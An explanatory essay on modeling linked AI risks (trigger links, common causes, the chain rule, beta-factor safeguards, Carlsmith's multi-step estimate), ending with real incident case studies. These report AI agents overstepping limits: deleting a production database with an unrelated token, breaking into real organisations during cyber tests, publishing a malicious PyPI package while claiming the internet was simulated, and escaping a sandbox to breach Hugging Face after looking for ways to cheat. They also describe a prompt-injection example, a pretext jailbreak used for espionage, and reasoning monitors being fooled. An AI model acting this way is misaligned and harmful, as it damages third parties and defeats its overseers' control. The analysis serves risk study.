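# Modeling how AI risks trigger one another and occur together

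## What is left out when each AI risk is scored separately?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence commonly keep a risk register, which lists each risk with its own likelihood, severity, owner and treatment. They score and rank the entries, then focus on those at the top. Governments do the same on a larger scale. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood against impact.

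Scoring risks one at a time works well when they are largely unrelated, but the risks of AI systems are often connected. One failure can set off the next, and one fault can disable several safeguards at once. Risk modeling tries to work out such connections in advance. Touzet and colleagues define it as combining two tasks, building scenarios that trace step by step how a source of danger could lead to damage and estimating how likely and how bad each scenario is. They also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence. Two events are dependent when learning that one happened changes the probability of the other.

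### An office assistant and its register

A hypothetical company gives its staff an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The agent, an office assistant, reads email from outside the company, drafts and sends replies, and can open the company's shared files to find information for them. The risk manager lists three things that could go wrong.

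A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For this company, tool misuse means the assistant uses its mailbox or file access in a way nobody authorised. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. The risk manager scores each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Owner | Treatment |
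|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 | 2 | 8 | Model team | Filter on incoming text |
| Tool misuse | 3 | 3 | 9 | Product team | Limits on the assistant's permissions |
| Data exfiltration | 2 | 5 | 10 | Security team | Check on outgoing messages |

A risk matrix is the same multiplication drawn as a grid.

| Severity ↓ / Likelihood → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 (exfiltration) | 15 | 20 | 25 |
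| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 (tool misuse) | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (jailbreak) | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the company treats scores up to 5 as low, 6 to 12 as medium, and 15 or more as high, and reports only high risks to the board. All three entries are medium, so the board hears about none of them.

Safety engineers call a source of risk a hazard and the resulting damage harm. The hazard in this case is an agent that reads text from strangers and can also open private files. The harm is the damage that follows once customers' contracts reach a competitor or a blackmailer. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs in a given period, such as a year, and severity is how bad it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many international product-safety standards are based on, defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. Multiplying their scores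 is about the simplest way to combine them.

An older definition, which Touzet and colleagues take from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 work, describes a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences. A row in a risk register keeps the likelihood and consequences but reduces the scenario to a name, such as "jailbreak". This leaves out the connections between risks, which are part of the scenario.

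### Trigger links and common causes

A stranger sends a company an email containing white text on a white background. The text instructs any AI assistant that reads it to find the current customer contracts and email them to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if its user had given it. A prompt injection comes from a third party and the user may never see it, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from a user who wants the model to break its developer's rules. Attackers can combine the two. Here, the white text also includes a jailbreak, a story about an urgent audit that gets the model to set aside its rule against sending confidential files. The assistant finds the contracts and sends them to the outside address.

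The register has three medium risks in it. The company has had one accident.

The rows in this accident have a trigger link between them, meaning that one failure makes a later failure possible or more likely. A series of failures linked in this way is a cascade. The likelihood column records neither. The 2 beside exfiltration represents a marginal probability, the probability of an event regardless of what else happens. After a successful jailbreak, the security team would want to know a conditional probability, written P(B|A), which is the probability of event B given that event A has happened. The two probabilities can differ greatly, and multiplying the separate likelihoods as if the events were unrelated can then make the estimate for the whole chain much too low.

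Severity is also hard to score one risk at a time. The risk manager gave jailbreaks a 2, probably with rude or embarrassing text in mind. If a jailbreak can lead to the loss of the contracts, the severity could be raised to 5. The entry's score would then be 20, which is high, but the loss of the contracts would count twice, once in each row. If the severity stays at 2, the model team, who may be able to stop the accident at the lowest cost, have little reason to spend more on preventing jailbreaks. A better filter on incoming text would also lower the risk of exfiltration, but the company would see the benefit only in the jailbreak row. I suspect no choice of scores fixes this, because each row has to either include or exclude the consequences of the failures that follow it.

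A common cause, by contrast, is one underlying fault or condition that makes several components or safeguards fail together. The treatment column lists a filter on incoming text and a check on outgoing messages, so an attacker appears to have to beat both. But if the company runs both on the same language model as the assistant, wording that the filter fails to recognise as an instruction may well get past the outgoing check too. Both failures would come from the same weakness in the model, rather than one causing the other. There is no row for recording that weakness, because the safeguards are listed in different rows under different owners. A shared supplier, a shared administrator password or one bad configuration change can also make several safeguards fail together.

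The difference matters when the company decides what to fix. Requiring a person to approve every message to an outside address makes the trigger link between misuse and exfiltration much weaker, but it doesn't remove the blind spot. A third filter on the same model would do little about it, while a rule that blocks attachments from the contracts folder would do more because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the text.

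Separate scores also leave out cases where one incident makes another less likely. If a jailbreak sets off an alarm and staff suspend the assistant's tools, for example, exfiltration is less likely that afternoon than on an ordinary day.

### Why organisations score separately anyway

Organisations have good reasons to score each risk separately. A risk register takes only a few meetings to create and needs very little data, which matters a lot for systems with short histories. It also gives every risk an owner, which may be more useful than the scores. Touzet and colleagues note that many organisations rely on descriptive categories or rating scales, partly because the science of measuring AI is under-developed.

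Modeling the links between risks takes more work than scoring each risk separately, and the work grows quickly. Three risks form three pairs, but a register of 40 risks has 780, before counting chains of three or more, and nobody has data for most of those pairs. Many of the pairs will also be irrelevant. The risk that the assistant leaks contracts probably has nothing to do with the risk that a separate hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, and the company loses nothing by scoring those two separately.

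The matrix also has a weakness unrelated to links between risks. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose likelihood 2 covers chances from 1% to 10% a year, and severity 5 covers losses from €10 million to €100 million. The cell that holds exfiltration then covers expected yearly losses from €100,000 to €10 million, a hundredfold range, all scored 10. Cox found that matrices perform worst, and can be worse than choosing at random, when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as they do in the assistant's register.

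### Standards and laboratory frameworks

General risk management standards allow more than a list of scores. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the main ones, including ISO 31000, which covers risks of every kind, and IEC 31010, a guide to assessment techniques. Under these standards, an organisation may express risk in words, scores or measured quantities, and the consequence–likelihood matrix is a common technique. According to the review, risk analysis also includes understanding the relationships within and between risks. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for information systems, states more directly that organisations combining several risks into one should consider whether one event would make another more or less likely.

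An organisation that ignores the links between risks cannot really blame the standards, but it lacks an agreed way of handling those links for AI. Ziosi and colleagues list the interdependencies among components, pathways and social conditions as an open problem, along with how to combine usage data, incident reports and test results in one model. They add that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems, which have one defined task, and that developers of general-purpose models have less guidance.

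Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, publish safety frameworks that set separate capability thresholds for each domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or closer review. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Version 3.0 of Google's framework has a threshold for models that help attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework describes a similar ability but doesn't assign it a risk level.

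Meta instead starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud or automated attacks on hardened networks, which is closer to a scenario. xAI had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber misuse. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had yet to specify thresholds. The comparison dates from January 2026, and companies revise these documents.

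A capability threshold has an advantage over a likelihood score because a company can test for it before anything goes wrong. But Touzet and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result. Separate thresholds for each domain also leave out links between domains. An intruder who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove its safeguards in every domain, so a security failure can trigger a biological one. A jailbreak that works on every kind of request would be a common cause, defeating the cyber and biological safeguards together. Testing each domain separately can leave a company with no estimate for either case.

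### What the EU and California require

European regulators have come closest to asking for the links between risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

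The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers providers of the most advanced models. It would not cover the company with the office assistant, though it might cover the developer of the underlying model. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also look for others and write scenarios for each risk they identify.

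Measure 3.3 then requires providers to model each risk using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", building on the scenarios and taking into account the information they have gathered. The glossary describes this modeling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Tracing trigger links fits that description, but the glossary does not name a method. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, and best practice means whatever providers accept as best at the time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Code leaves the term undefined in practice and that experts have reached no consensus on what it should cover.

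Other parts of the chapter give mixed guidance on whether to assess risks separately or together. Under Measure 3.4, a signatory may report its estimate as a risk matrix, even a purely verbal one such as "unlikely" by "high". Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers for each risk in terms of model capabilities, much as the laboratories' frameworks already do. But the same measure requires them to determine whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, which they can't judge properly without some view of how the individual risks are connected. An appendix lists the ability to trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions among the characteristics that signatories consider when they identify risks. After a serious incident, signatories must also report the chain of events that led to it, but beforehand they could arguably satisfy Measure 3.4 with four separate scores.

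The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors and draws on national and international standards. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not prescribe a modeling method, and a developer could comply without modeling any link between risks.

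The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves unclear how to count harms that share a cause. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The statute's definitions do not include "single incident". If one flaw in a widely used model let attackers into a thousand companies in the same week, and each company lost $2 million, the losses would total $2 billion. They could be treated as one incident because they share a cause, or as a thousand incidents because each company was broken into separately.

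In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that would move away from that trust, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These are proposals, and the current law still lets developers choose their method.

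## How wrong can the answer be if linked risks are treated as independent?

Events that are not dependent are independent, which means that P(B|A) = P(B). The probability of both is then simply P(A) × P(B). For dependent events that shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the chain rule gives the right one:

P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A, B)

The commas stand for "and". The rule multiplies the marginal probability of the first event by the conditional probability of each later event, given all the earlier ones. It holds for any number of events, whether or not they are linked.

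### The assistant's chain in numbers

Suppose the company with the office assistant somehow knew the following probabilities for the coming year. The numbers are invented.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 20% |
| Tool misuse, if there is a jailbreak | 50% |
| Tool misuse, if there is none | 2.5% |
| Exfiltration, if there is misuse | 40% |
| Exfiltration, if there is none | 0.23% |

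Suppose also that a jailbreak makes exfiltration more likely only by making misuse more likely, so the 40% chance of exfiltration after misuse applies whether or not a jailbreak came first. Misuse can happen with or without a jailbreak, so its marginal probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 12%. The same calculation for exfiltration gives 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.88 × 0.0023, or about 5%.

The risk manager could correctly enter 20%, 12% and 5% in the register. Multiplying them as if the risks were independent gives a 0.12% chance that all three happen, or about one year in 800. The chain rule, which accounts for the links between the risks, gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%, or one year in 25. The independent estimate is too low by a factor of about 33.

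The assumption has the opposite effect on the chance that anything goes wrong, which it overstates. Three independent risks of this size would give the company a 33% chance of at least one failure in the year. The true figure is 22%, because the failures tend to happen in the same years. The company would expect years with failures to be more common than they are, and would be unprepared for how bad those years are.

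The marginal probabilities are right here only because the calculation accounted for the links between risks. A security team that considered stolen laptops and dishonest employees, but not the assistant, might put the probability of exfiltration at 0.23% instead of 5%. That error is nearly as large as the one from assuming independence, and the team would make it before multiplying any probabilities.

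### Safeguards that fail together

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards in an attacker's way, so that one can fail without causing an accident. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if the safeguards fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their individual chances of missing it. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%.

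As layers are added, the calculated chance that all of them fail becomes tiny. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether AI safety techniques fail in the same ways, includes an example in which this chance is one in ten billion, assuming independence. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would give that figure. Nobody could confirm such a low probability by testing the whole system, so the figure is only as reliable as the assumption of independence.

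Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries often allow for common causes with the beta-factor model. It splits each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction, β (beta), comes from a shared cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest occur independently. If β is 10%, a safeguard's 10% failure rate divides into 1% shared and 9% separate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for two barriers with a shared cause. Adding a third is straightforward:

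P(all fail) ≈ q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Here q_cc is the probability of the shared failure, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities that each safeguard fails from a cause the others don't share. With the numbers above, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³, or about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the independent figure, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures come from causes the others don't share.

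| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 1.07% |
| 50% | 5.01% |
| 100% | 10% |

Almost all of the 1.07% comes from the shared part, which more layers of the same kind can't reduce. A fourth safeguard would lower the figure only to 1.01%, whereas it would cut the risk tenfold if the safeguards were independent. Even ten layers would fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times more often than the one in ten billion expected under independence. Halving β to 5% would reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth safeguard.

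*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* stresses that multiple safeguards are not necessarily independent. Building them in different ways can help but doesn't guarantee independence. Even if a safeguard rarely fails, another may fail every time it does.

Someone still has to supply a value for β. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, has a checklist that engineers use to score a system's design and operation, and they then convert the score into β. Choosing a value is harder for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the model to software in digital control systems, but found too little data to set its parameters in the usual way. The 10% used here for an AI filter is only an illustration, although researchers have begun to measure how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

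The beta-factor model also treats the shared cause as either present or absent. But differences in how hard attacks are to stop can be enough to make safeguards fail together. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each of three safeguards misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are skilfully written and each safeguard misses 82% of those. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, all three miss 5.5% of attacks, which is 55 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent overall. The real rate could be higher, because attackers who learn which attacks work will send more of them.

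### How far the answer can move

Dependence can also lower a risk. Suppose an organisation has ten risks, each with a 5% chance of happening this year. Everything in the table below is consistent with those individual probabilities.

| How the risks are related | At least one happens | Three or more happen | All ten happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| They are independent | 40% | 1.2% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
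| They always coincide | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For example, if one failure led staff to shut the system down, it would prevent the other nine, and the first row would be close to the truth. If all ten failures came from the same faulty update, the last row would be closer.

The two extreme rows are cases of general limits, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any set of risks with known marginals p₁ to pₙ:

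- The chance of at least one lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all, capped at 100%.
- The chance of all of them lies between max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest single probability.

For the assistant, the chance of the whole chain must lie between 0% and 5%. The true value of 4% is near the top, as expected when each failure makes the next much more likely. Similarly, three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time can all fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. Calculating these limits doesn't require knowing how the failures are linked, so the upper limit is a useful first check. A company that could tolerate a 5% chance of the full chain could accept the risk without knowing the links.

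### When the links make no difference

Some questions have the same answer however the risks are linked. Suppose a jailbreak costs the company €50,000, misuse costs €500,000 and exfiltration costs €10 million. The expected yearly loss, meaning the average over many such years, is:

0.20 × €50,000 + 0.12 × €500,000 + 0.05 × €10,000,000 = €570,000

The total would be the same if the three risks were independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. An organisation that budgets only for average losses can add up the rows of its register.

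Two conditions apply. The marginal probabilities have to be right, which can be difficult without tracing the links, as with the security team's 0.23%. The loss from the failures together also has to equal the sum of the losses from each alone. If the attacker has taken over the assistant's mailbox as well as the contracts, the company may be slower to warn its customers, and the combined loss could be higher than that sum.

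Dependence does change the chance of a very large loss, which matters a great deal to insurers and regulators. If each of the ten risks above costs €1 million, the expected loss is €500,000 in every row of the table. However, a company that could survive losing €2 million but not €3 million would have a 0%, 1.2% or 5% chance of ruin, depending on the row.

Treating linked risks as independent can also distort the estimated value of a safeguard. Suppose a better filter on incoming text halves the chance of a jailbreak, from 20% to 10%. If the risks were independent, the filter would save the company an average of €5,000 a year. With the links included, the filter also lowers the chance of misuse from 12% to 7.25% and the chance of exfiltration from 5% to about 3.1%, so it saves about €218,000 a year, more than 40 times as much. The company could undervalue the filter by this much even if its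 estimate of the total expected loss were correct.

### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

Arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe often use the same multiplication, with far less evidence for each number. One much-discussed example is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, accurately model what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, each time assuming that the earlier premises were true.

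| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
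| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is valid by the chain rule because every probability is conditional, but the inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith described them as subjective and unstable, and found that the answer ranged from about 1% with low estimates for the premises to about 40% with high ones. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

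Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such calculations tend to give probabilities that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The first problem he lists, in a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people fail to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by the time the earlier stages had happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Silver's figures implied that even after passing four of them, Trump would have only a 50% chance at each of the last two, or 25% for both. A low estimate at the outset may have been reasonable, but a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times was probably stronger than Silver had assumed.

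Treating linked risks as independent can make a disaster look far less likely than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose six things must go wrong for a disaster to happen, and that society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling technology. Each thing goes wrong 10% of the time in a competent society and 90% of the time in an incompetent one. Each therefore has an overall probability of 50%, and treating the six as independent gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.1⁶ + 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27%, because the first few failures would be strong evidence of incompetence, which would make the later ones close to 90% likely. Competence is a common cause of all six, much as the shared language model was for the company's two filters.

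Yudkowsky's other two complaints are that people leave out alternative routes to the same outcome, and that they prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Carlsmith anticipated versions of all three. He warns that readers may underestimate how correlated the premises are, and he calls his 5% estimate a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for those other routes.

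The report also restates the argument with three premises, which again gives about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps did not distort the estimate, because Carlsmith deliberately tried to keep the versions consistent. Modest changes to the conditional probabilities affect the result more. Raising the third, fourth and fifth premises from 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60% would increase it from 5% to 14%.

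Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave roughly the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. Soares took a gap that wide as a sign of real disagreement about AI, but also objected to the form of the argument, because one could just as well list the things that must go right. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. On this view, breaking either outcome into required steps tends to make it look unlikely.

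In a reply published alongside those comments, Carlsmith argued that only some outcomes require several things to happen. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, so survival doesn't need all three of Soares's conditions. But a catastrophe of the kind in the report can hardly happen unless someone builds powerful AI and people then lose control of it. Carlsmith also doubted that routes outside the six premises made up close to half of the total risk. This seems a good answer to the complaint about missing routes, but it does less to settle whether the later probabilities are high enough.

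The dispute came up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and multiplied five stages to reach a 2.6% chance of catastrophe, saying that each estimate already assumed the earlier stages had gone badly. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that intending to condition on the earlier stages doesn't mean one has done it well enough, especially when the estimates come from general uncertainty about each step. Harms imagined someone giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, so a careless choice of steps can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it.

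In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested identifying whatever drives several premises at once and making it a premise of its own. In the invented example, that would mean first estimating how competent society is, then estimating the six failures separately for each level of competence.

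## How have AI failures led to one another in real incidents?

Real cases are a good starting point for finding shared causes or conditional probabilities. In 2025 and 2026, several companies published unusually detailed accounts of AI incidents, and the best are detailed enough to trace how each failure led to the next.

### An agent that deleted a database

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), reports that the agent erased the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

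There was no attacker. Crane had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), when a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a fix instead of asking and found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token for one small job, but the AI education company SmarterX reports that it gave control of the whole account. The agent used it to send the deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. Tom's Hardware reported that anyone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

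The chain could have ended at several points. The agent could have stopped when the credential failed. If the token had been limited to its original job, the agent could not have used it to delete anything. Railway later added a 48-hour delay on commands sent by software, which would have left time to undo the mistake. The backups should have been the final safeguard, but they were tied to the storage volume, so the agent deleted both the data and the backups with one command. Railway later recovered the data.

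Mahmoud Abdelwahab pointed out on Railway's blog that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Agents often confuse live systems with test systems, and Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online learning community, lost years of course data to a mistake of this kind. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup error on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real website from duplicates it could safely remove. Grigorev said in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the first mistake was putting a second project on the first one's network to save money.

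### An attack in harmless-looking pieces

Attackers build such chains on purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations.

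| Step | What happened | What it made possible | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences | Claude took on work it would normally refuse | Checking who the customers were |
| Search | Claude mapped the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses | A choice of ways in | Spotting the pattern across many requests |
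| Break-in | An operator approved, and Claude exploited a weakness | Access to credentials inside the network | The target fixing the weakness |
| Spread | Claude tried the stolen credentials on other internal systems | Access to databases and powerful accounts | Credentials that worked on only one system |
| Theft | Claude extracted and sorted data, and an operator approved what to keep | Intelligence, and lasting access for other teams | Limits and alarms on outgoing data |

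Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so the safeguards listed for the targets are inferred. Anthropic's own detection systems eventually picked up the sustained activity. The company then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

These are trigger links because each step supplied what the next one needed. The group hid the links from Claude by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Much like a risk register, a filter that judges requests one at a time can miss the links between them. Scanning a network or testing a password may be ordinary security work, but doing one after the other against somebody who hasn't agreed to it is dangerous.

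Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work. This helped the victims, because the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. A model of this campaign that treats every AI error as making harm more likely would therefore get the direction of this effect wrong.

### One misconfiguration and four incidents

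AI laboratories test how well their models can hack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for cases where a model had reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case and examined the first three in much more depth.

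The four incidents involved four different models and had a common cause, but none triggered another. The same outside partner had built all the exercises, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet although the models had been told they had no access. The instructions also did not list which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had left out the cyber safeguards it ships with released models to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

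That fix alone would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

The models also went wrong in different ways once they were online. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the company was real but assumed it must be part of the exercise, and took credentials and data from it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding the company was real and stopping.

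### A mistaken belief carried from step to step

Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company, and it found a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from, and wait for the company to install it.

Anthropic numbered Mythos 5's actions, so the order of events is unusually clear. The model reached the internet at action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It took well over a thousand more actions to get an email address that PyPI would accept and then publish the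 package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

A closed connection would have stopped this chain at action 30, and a list of permitted targets might have stopped it at action 60. PyPI's registration checks delayed it for most of the run. The final break-in also depended on the security company running unknown code on a machine that held live credentials.

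Through nearly all of this, the model believed, or at least repeatedly said, that everything was simulated. Anthropic later showed the outputs from the run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1% of them. When asked soon after it committed to the plan whether its actions might affect real systems, the model acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of answers, but by action 250 it did so in about 15%.

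Whether the belief caused the later steps is less clear. Anthropic reran the model from action 67 with extra evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the extra evidence. If the belief had caused those actions, weakening it should have reduced them. But when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route.

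In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, it revised that view and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. The cause affects which safeguard would help. Clearer signs that a system is real would break the chain of failures if the model simply mistook the system for an unreal one, but would do little if the model held that belief partly as an excuse to carry on.

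The model's stated belief that the internet was simulated could also have made a safeguard fail, because a monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's argument for that belief.

### From an impossible test to Hugging Face

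The longest published chain of AI failures began with tasks that may have had no solution. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI later reported in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and eventually got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

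| Step | What happened | What it made possible | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved tasks | Agents worked at length on tasks that no model had solved | A search for ways to cheat | Removing the tasks |
| Message board | Agents left one another notes in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages | One agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others | Separate storage for each agent |
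| Escape | Agents used an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | A search for test material and exposed credentials | A second barrier that didn't depend on Artifactory |
| Foothold | Agents took over an unprotected application on a cloud service and used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials | Uploads to Hugging Face | A login on the application, and users cancelling exposed credentials |
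| Break-in | A malicious dataset made Hugging Face's processing system reveal secrets and run commands | Credentials for internal systems | Processing uploads on machines that held no secrets |
| Spread | Agents gained administrator-level access to connected systems in under 13 hours | Copies of private code and data | Narrower permissions and a faster response to alarms |

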